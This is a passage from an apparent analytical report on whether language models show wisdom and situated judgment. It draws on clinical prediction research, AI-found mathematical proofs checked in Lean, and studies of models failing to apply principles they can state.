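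Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. The formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl warn experts not to take this case as much support for overruling formulas themselves. Anyone can see a cast and knows how it restricts movement, whereas a parole board that makes an exception usually relies on a doubtful fact with a doubtful connection to reoffending. Grove and Meehl add that if experts were mostly right when they overruled formulas, they would have predicted more accurately than the formulas overall.

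That argument is too hasty, as they partly concede. Experts also depart from formulas unintentionally when they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and those errors could hide a smaller number of justified exceptions. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that addressed the question.

A prediction is also only part of a decision. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it, and who might refuse it if five in a hundred died. He is right to ask for the percentages, but he still has to decide how much risk of death is worth taking to be rid of his illness.

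### The four parts of situated judgment

Formulas, then, do one part of the work better than experts but cannot do some of the rest. This report divides situated judgment, which means deciding well in a particular case, into four parts: knowing local facts, noticing, weighing and carrying out. The division is a working tool for sorting the evidence about models, and none of these authors proposed it. Hayek's argument is mainly about local facts, McDowell's about noticing, and the research on formulas about weighing.

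McDowell would object to the word "weighing". He thinks that a courageous person does not balance the danger against the reasons for standing firm, because those reasons silence the danger, so that it gives him no reason to run. But he has still settled how much the danger counts, so the word can cover his case too.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to start a blood thinner for a frail woman of 84 who lives alone. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. The drug makes a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely, and doctors have point scores for both risks, much like Burgess's count. The drug protects her only while she takes it regularly, and lately she has been forgetting her pills. Suppose the best decision is to prescribe it and have a carer call every morning to see that she takes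 it.

Local facts are facts about a particular person, place and moment that no general source contains. The weekly pill box in the woman's kitchen, still half full on Sunday, is the one that matters here. She does not mention it and her records do not show it, so the doctor prescribes the drug and arranges no help. His reasoning may be faultless, but he could not have learned about the box from anything written about atrial fibrillation, though he might have by asking her.

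Now suppose she has brought the box and puts it on his desk while she looks for her glasses. The doctor sees it and goes on talking about strokes. If asked whether missed doses matter with this drug, he would say at once that they do. He has failed at noticing, which means seeing which features of a situation matter before anyone points them out.

A more observant doctor asks about the box. He also learns that she has fallen twice this winter, and that she is far more afraid of a stroke that would put her in a nursing home than of dying from a bleed. These facts favor different decisions, so he has to decide how much each one counts. Last month another of his patients fell and died of bleeding in the brain. With that death on his mind, he treats her falls as decisive and refuses her the drug. A point score might have corrected his estimate of her bleeding risk, but it would not have shown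 him how much her fear of the nursing home should count.

Carrying out is acting on the judgment one has reached. A doctor can get everything else right, decide on both the drug and the carer, and write the prescription. But his clinic is running forty minutes late, so he puts off calling the care service until after lunch, and then forgets.

The doctor who never knew about the box, the one who ignored it and the one who forgot to ring all send the woman home with the same prescription and no carer. Her notes would not show which part of the doctor's judgment had failed. To find out, a colleague would have to ask him whether he had seen the box and, if so, what he had meant to do about it.

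## How strong are language models at abstract reasoning, and is that theoretical wisdom?

A proof is much easier to check than a doctor's decision, because every step is on the page and a computer can verify it. The evidence about models is therefore clearest in mathematics, where in autumn 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems.

In September, the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's proof showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hours before the announcement, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician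 Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had used AI to extend a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), an expert on these equations, explains that the method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow, lets the slower parts of the flow amplify them until they take over, and then repeats. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof of blow-up with no outside force.

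In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out about a dozen from computer science and nearby fields, any of which could have been the result of the year in its area. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of calculation.

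Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", which now understates its ability.

### What VP ≠ VNP means

VP ≠ VNP is the easiest of these results to explain. It concerns two calculations on a matrix, which is a table of numbers. If a 2 × 2 matrix has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below them, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger matrix, both are sums of products, with one product for every way to choose an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, while the permanent simply adds them all. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the 3 × 3 matrix that contains the numbers 1 to 9 in order, and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

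Permanents are useful for counting. Suppose each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

Calculating the determinant or the permanent of a large matrix from its definition is impractical, since even a 20 × 20 matrix requires adding about 2.4 billion billion products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. This takes only a few thousand operations. The same method doesn't work for the permanent, because subtracting rows changes it.

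Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture concerns algebraic circuits, which are procedures that use only addition and multiplication and can reuse earlier results. A circuit is small if the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains the two classes in the conjecture's name. VP contains roughly whatever small circuits can calculate. VNP is defined more broadly, and the permanent is one of its hardest members, so a small circuit for the permanent would make the two classes equal.

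Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size for any circuit that calculates the permanent. Apart from a constant in the exponent, it is:

> 2^((log *n*)^(4/3)), which equals *n*^((log *n*)^(1/3))

The second form shows why this is enough. The power to which *n* is raised is the cube root of log *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed number as *n* grows. It grows very slowly, reaching 10 only when *n* has about 300 digits. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2^*n* operations. The true minimum could therefore be far higher than either bound. He adds that both proofs seem to finish with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

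The theorem leaves open the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Gil points out that a computer can also work on the individual binary digits of a number, and a method that does this might still calculate permanents quickly. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

### What a proof checker establishes

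Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which has to accept every proof. Since the kernel might contain a bug, its developers recommend also running independently written checkers.

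Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much can now depend on these programs. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes below any given number is always close to a known estimate. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Nobody could have read the code in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the same as the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library that experts have vetted. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proved never to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files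 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the whole proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The statement of a theorem needs more human attention than the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is that no natural numbers satisfy the equation, but 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

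A correct proof can also be a proof of something else. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily be misled. (OpenAI withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.)

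A proof checker verifies that an exact statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to judge whether it is the one mathematicians care about.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Most tests of abstract reasoning require only an answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that give the right answers have found the right rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers wrote 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

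The researchers tested three models and asked each to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They gave the puzzles to the models either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They then compared the results with those of people who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study. Members of the team sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples at all. These are the results when the models could also write and run computer code:

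| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct text answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% (from images) |

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Renumbering the colours would not have changed the puzzle for a person, but it could have made Claude's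 rule fail.

The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks in the table. The models saw digits, which have a numerical order that colours in an image lack. People might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen digits, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. The team also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. A model might also state one rule and use another, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. Some errors instead made the models look worse. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right.

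The study tested only models from 2025, so its figure of 27% should not be applied to the models that proved theorems in autumn 2026. It does show that a score alone is not enough to identify which rule a solver has found. A checked proof is much better evidence, because a pattern that happens to hold in three examples cannot prove a statement about every matrix. The theorem is true whatever shortcuts the model took while searching for its proof.

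### Proofs that give no reasons

Aristotle's *sophia* includes demonstrated knowledge, which is the part of it that models come closest to having. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from three axioms would clearly be a demonstration. But Aristotle wanted the best demonstrations to explain their conclusions as well. In the *Posterior Analytics*, he says that one can prove that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle. This proof shows that they are near but not why, since their nearness is the reason they do not twinkle.

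De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, similarly distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. They argue that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gave an answer but not yet a solution, because a solution needs both kinds of proof. In the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it, so a long and correct proof was good evidence that its author understood the subject. A proof produced by AI may not be evidence of such understanding.

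Some of the new proofs are hard to understand. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture. She could not read the AI's paper without help from another AI, and complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used.

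But a proof that people cannot follow may still contain ideas, and may just be badly written. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganized a different AI-found proof, about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. With some help from Claude models, they divided it into four main steps and connected each to existing work. That proof evidently contained ideas that people could understand, but it is too early to know whether the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis do too.

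The points above concern what human readers understand, as does most of De Toffoli and Duede's argument. Whether the model understood is a separate question. Aristotle's young students say true things about nature without conviction, because they have learned the words but not the reasons. The Unique Games paper has nearly the opposite fault, because its argument is valid but poorly explained. The model is therefore hard to dismiss as merely repeating phrases, since it could not have copied the proof of an open conjecture from a book. The proofs provide no evidence about whether a model has conviction, but one could test whether it gives up a theorem it has just proved when a user offers a plausible but bad argument against it.

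### First principles and worthwhile questions

*Sophia* also requires *nous*, the grasp of first principles that the mind reaches by induction from cases. The grid puzzles test this on a small scale, since a solver sees several cases and has to find the general rule behind them. The 2025 models quite often settled on a rule that fitted the cases but was not the one behind them. The big theorems test *nous* less directly, because people supplied the axioms and most of the basic definitions, and a model can reason correctly from an axiom without seeing why anyone should accept it.

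New concepts are better evidence of theoretical wisdom. Moshkovitz says that the Unique Games proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information that differs from the ones specialists had tried. Finding a definition that makes a hard problem solvable is at least close to seeing what is fundamental in it. But she suspects there may be another proof that uses a more natural code. If she is right, the model found a code that works without seeing what is fundamental in the problem.

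People had also picked the questions. Valiant posed his in 1979 and Riemann posed his in 1859. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The model's share was larger for VP ≠ VNP. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal Claude model discovered the proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. But specialists had already considered the problem important for decades.

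What counts as a good solution to a problem can depend on why the problem matters. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) explained that a Navier–Stokes solution would make little practical difference to weather forecasting, since people already simulate fluids well. He valued the problem as a source of further advances and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose, a risk that someone who cared only about the answer would miss.

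There is a little evidence that models can recognize what is worth pursuing. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it reached a different result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognizing that the result deserved a paper is a modest judgment about what matters in mathematics, and is much easier than choosing, from thousands of questions that nobody has called important, the few that will open up a field.

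### Wise about mathematics, or only good at it?

Models are more likely to count as wise on Baehr's account of wisdom in a domain than on Aristotle's, because Baehr's does not require knowledge of the highest things. The strongest evidence is for his third condition, competence at applying one's understanding to new questions, since the autumn results cover many unrelated areas and none of the answers were known. There is some evidence for the second, a grasp of how the parts of the domain fit together, because Tao says that, from a very early look, the Riemann proof seems to draw on the full power of two large bodies of modern theory. There is much less evidence for the first, knowing what is basic, because a proof shows which statements depend on which but not which are central. There is little evidence for the fourth, responding appropriately to one's conclusions, beyond Claude's suggestion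 that somebody check its work. Baehr could reasonably call such a model highly competent in mathematics and wait for more evidence before calling it wise.

Grimm would not call it wise at all, since he thinks a domain requires less wisdom the more a formula can settle its questions. His argument is less convincing for finding proofs than for checking them. A checker can settle whether a finished proof is valid, but Alpöge had no formula for finding one. By Grimm's test, the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have required a good deal of wisdom.

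Still, his objection applies quite well to the evidence so far. People have judged the models mainly by whether their proofs are valid, which a program can check. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and unify areas that had seemed separate. No program can check the quality of that work, and people chose the questions in the autumn's most famous results.

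## Do language models apply the principles they can state?

A proof applies definitions and rules at every step, so in mathematics the best models can clearly use the principles they state. Aristotle gives a reason to test separately whether they can do so in other areas. In Book VII, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how someone can know what is good for him and still act against it, and answers that a person can have knowledge without using it. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that a certain kind of food is dry, yet not know, or not have in mind, that the food in front of him is of that kind. The examples of the drunk who recites Empedocles and the beginners who string together the phrases of a science come from the same chapter.

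In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A boy who normally makes legal chess moves knows how to play even if he cannot state the rules, while a boy who can recite the rules but cannot make the moves does not. Ryle denied that skill consists of consulting a rule and then acting on it, because that would lead to a regress like Kant's.

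People treat a good explanation as evidence of ability. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a principle expects the pupil to solve new problems with it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that this is a quick way to judge competence, because it does not require a record of what the person has done. But it works only if people who can explain a principle can usually apply it.

### Defining a concept and using it

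Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the misunderstandings that people actually have. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does and still pass the exam. They call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

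Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task using the concepts it had defined correctly: judging whether an example was an instance of the concept, writing an instance that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 27.5% of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

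These figures combine very different results. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in writing or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory. The game theory tasks required much more than understanding the concept. One was to write a 3 × 3 payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing), sometimes with no number repeated. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong at the first attempt. In psychology, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists on a Reddit post, and a sensible person might disagree with it.

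One of the paper's own examples is more convincing. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It seemed to recognise this when asked.

Mancoridis and colleagues also used an automatic test in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and later grades its own answers. In one example, the researchers asked a Claude model how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but not grandparents, and it correctly chose second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers," and answered that the two people were third cousins. When later asked to grade this answer, the model rejected it.

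One can check the answer by going down the family tree:

> The two grandpas are brothers, so they share parents.
> Their children share grandparents, so they are first cousins.
> Their grandchildren, who include the dad and the mom, share great-grandparents, so they are second cousins.
> The two people at the reunion are one generation further down, so they are third cousins.

Claude stated the principle and applied it correctly to a harder case, but failed to apply it when checking the result and rejected its own correct answer. Mancoridis and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure of understanding, because a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. However, the example shows that Claude used the principle unreliably rather than that it was unable to use it.

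Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a model also scores worse if it makes an arithmetic slip and catches it on rereading, which most people would call being careful.

### Working out the best choice and making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a model contradicting itself within a single answer, rather than across separate queries as in the second-cousins example. They gave Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, a game with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player does not know. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing only the best button found so far is risky, because an untried one may be better.

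A standard method, called the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

> score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of turns so far and *n* is how many times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It shrinks as *n* grows, and it is infinite for a button the player hasn't pressed, so the method tries every button at least once.

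The researchers told Gemma to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations ranked the right button highest in 87% of cases. When they did, Gemma chose that button only 21% of the time, and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

In the example the paper prints in full, Gemma had pressed only blue and green. It assigned blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and every other button infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. It added that the untried buttons had high priority, but that green's score was high enough to justify another try. Its arithmetic for blue and green was also wrong, but correcting it would still have left the untried buttons with the highest scores.

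Schmied and colleagues also tried making the model press every button once at the start. Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as the standard method. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had information about, but it did not gather that information on its own, even after writing down a rule to do so. Of the four parts of situated judgment, this is mostly a failure of carrying out.

They tested only Gemma 2 models, and the largest of these was far from the best available even in 2025. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test, with three options, on the even smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. That model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and then acted on its reasoning 41.6% of the time, compared with about a third if it had chosen at random. Its main problem was that it rarely worked out the right choice.

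### When explanations and results come apart

In all of Gemma's failures, the model reasoned soundly but chose badly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports both this failure and its reverse in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. He gave it two tuning tasks. In each, the model looked at measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and observed the result.

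The first job was to make programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. The hardware measurements showed little about what was slowing a program down. The second job was to adjust a small neural network's hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. In this job, the language model had direct evidence of whether the network was learning well.

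| Job | Change improved the result | Explanation fitted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler test, Claude proposed a change meant to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate barely changed, so the speedup must have come from something else. With the neural network, Claude correctly identified a change in training method as the cause of unstable learning. It then tried to fix this by limiting the size of the updates, but the network's error score on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

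The gap between action and explanation is 31 points in one task and 30 points in the opposite direction in the other, a swing of 61 points. The size of the swing is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.1 to 91.3 points. The hyperparameter experiment ran for ten rounds, so its percentages may mean six and nine decisions out of ten. In a further test that varied how much history the model saw, its average success at compiler tuning never exceeded 33%, so the 72% looks unreliable too.

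The two jobs also differ in ways besides what the model could observe. One had 12 possible changes and the other had 24, and a model could have learned from the decades of advice programmers have written about compilers. Chacón Sartori acknowledges these differences and claims only that the reversal is possible, which is about as much as evidence from two jobs can support.

He uses Ryle's terms to describe the compiler result as knowing how without knowing that, and the hyperparameter result as the reverse. He also compares the hyperparameter result to having what Aristotle called contemplative knowledge without practical wisdom. The comparison with Ryle works better. Aristotle's contemplative knowledge concerns the highest things, which don't include why a particular network failed to learn, and he would have counted both the diagnosis and the repair as craft.

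### Finding a rule and building with it

A model may fail at a practical task because it cannot apply a rule or because it never found the rule. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, tried to separate these two causes using the computer game Minecraft. Eight models had to build circuits that lit a number of lamps in a set pattern. The signal in these circuits weakens by one unit per block and runs out after 15 blocks. A component called a repeater restores the signal, but also delays it and passes it in only one direction. A design that works for four lamps can therefore fail for 32.

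The researchers first let each model work alone. They then added hints about what to investigate, such as the direction of signal flow, without giving the answers. Finally they added an assistant, run by the same model, that carried out controlled experiments and wrote the rules it discovered in a shared notebook. These are the success rates for four of the models:

| Model | Alone | With hints | With hints and assistant |
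|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

The hints roughly doubled the success of the best models, so much of the problem was that the models did not know what they needed to find out. Knowing what to find out is closer to noticing than to applying a rule.

Zhou and colleagues call the remaining failures the application gap, which is 36 points for Gemini 3 Pro. In one failed circuit for 32 lamps, the model placed repeaters backwards and cut off 24 of the lamps. But the gap also includes trouble with spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of a long task, and the assistant may have missed some rules. The 36 points are therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails to apply a rule it has. The researchers think the gap is shrinking quickly in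 the best models. *GENSTRAT* (2026) is consistent with this, since the leading models in its strategy games fully exploited a good strategy only when told what it was, which suggests that their difficulty was in finding it.

### Do people show the same gap?

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Aristotle's beginners are a counterexample, and so are students who cram for exams. People also give false accounts of their own successes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 review, cited by Chacón Sartori, that healthy people often invent plausible reasons for their choices. None of the four main studies gave its tasks to people, so they cannot show that the gap is wider in models than in humans.

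Some of the failures look unlike human ones. Someone who had just written "infinity" next to three buttons would hardly then say that a button marked 1.47 had the highest score. Chacón Sartori adds that a doctor who can diagnose a disease but not treat it usually knows this and refers the patient, whereas Claude proposed its remedies with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work. He did not measure its confidence systematically, so this is only an impression. If it is right, users would get no warning when a good diagnosis was followed by a bad remedy.

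### Have newer models closed it?

Part of the gap comes from making models do everything in words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that can write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out themselves. Having them run the algorithm as a computer program avoids the problem. A few lines of code that picked the button with the highest score would have pressed one that Gemma had not tried.

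Letting a model reason at length before it answers also helps. In one of the Potemkin tests, models wrote examples of a concept and later judged whether they were genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. But longer reasoning did not always improve a model's actions. When Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 think for longer, its explanations and results mismatched less often, but it did worse at tuning.

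The best recent evidence on stronger models is *From Knowing to Acting*, in which Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which outside tools (such as a weather service) a task required, and separately observed which tools it used. On tasks that always required tools, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B named the right ones but used the wrong ones 44% of the time, compared with 4% for the reasoning version.

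On tasks that required tools for some steps and not for others, GPT-5.5 named the right tools and then used the wrong ones in 57% of cases. It still completed 85% of these tasks, so many of its errors must have been harmless, like looking up the capital of France when it already knew the answer. GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its own judgment here, but this often wasted only time and money.

Other work also finds that models fail to act on information they have. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) attributes some failures in simple grid worlds to how models turn information into action, not to missing information. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer care and found that several mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not commit to it.

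*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a larger gap in Qwen 2.5 7B. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity told dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier shows only that the information was somewhere inside the model, and some of it would be there simply because the model had read the case.

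In mid-2026, models can therefore still state the right principle or judgment and then act against it, but the specific rates from 2025 do not apply to current models. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the Potemkin tests on 2026 models, and the greedy choices that Schmied and colleagues measured may be much rarer in models that reason for longer and can run code.

The strongest models may fail in a different way. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied how models bid when the rules make it safest to bid what an item is really worth to them. Weaker models could bid in ways that were inconsistent with what they said about the rules. The paper does not extend this finding to frontier models, which often explained correctly why honest bidding was safe. But some frontier models treated the decision as a mathematics problem and produced a correct derivation for the wrong set of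 rules. They could state a principle and work out its consequences, but they had not recognised which principle the case called for, an ability Kant thought no further rule could supply.

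## How well do language models judge particular situations?

Language models do well on tests that psychologists and employers use to measure judgment in particular situations. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask what to do or how somebody feels. Models have done much less well at running a small shop for months, where nobody describes the situation for them.

### Choosing between described options

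Employers use situational judgment tests to find out how applicants would handle awkward moments at work. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compares five chatbots with 276 people applying to become pilots on one such test, about teamwork. For each of 12 situations, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. The answer key is based on 109 experts' ratings of how effective each action would be, and scores can range from −24 to 24. The key was not public, so the chatbots could not have memorized it.

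The pilot applicants averaged 14.2. Over ten attempts each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft's Copilot 17.5 and you.com's assistant 16.8. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants. This was a demanding comparison because pilot applicants tend to do particularly well on these tests.

The chatbots also seemed to have a sense of how good each action was. Their effectiveness ratings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 with the experts' ratings, and when they missed the best action, they mostly chose the next best. But in one situation, no chatbot found the best action in any attempt, although 59% of the applicants did. Gemini and you.com sometimes called an action the best on one attempt and the worst on another.

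Models did even better on tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests. People had averaged 56% in the original validation studies. In one question, a colleague you like tells you he is losing his job and starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he has calmed down a bit, cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him, and telling him the meeting is extremely important.

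The gap of 25 points probably exaggerates the models' advantage. The answer to the question about the colleague comes from a theory of conflict management, and most of the other answers also come from psychological theories. A model that has read the theories could do well on the tests without being much help to someone in distress. The questions for several of the tests are also online, so the models may have seen them in training. However, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard as the originals, so the model could evidently invent plausible emotional situations as well as recognize published ones.

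Other tests use short stories about what people believe or mean. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes an earlier comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on irony, hints and false beliefs, but did worse on faux pas, where a character says something tactless without realizing it.

A model's right answer does not show why the model gave it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Mittelstädt and colleagues likewise warn that a chatbot that recommends tactful behaviour will not necessarily behave tactfully. Still, models from 2024 could weigh the considerations in a briefly described situation about as well as most people, and sometimes better.

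### What a written case has already settled

The question about the crying colleague includes almost everything that matters and very little else, so its writer has already done the work of noticing what is relevant. In a real office, he might say he is fine and ask in a flat voice who will take over his projects, while you are looking for your laptop charger. You would have to notice his voice before you could decide whether to be late for your meeting.

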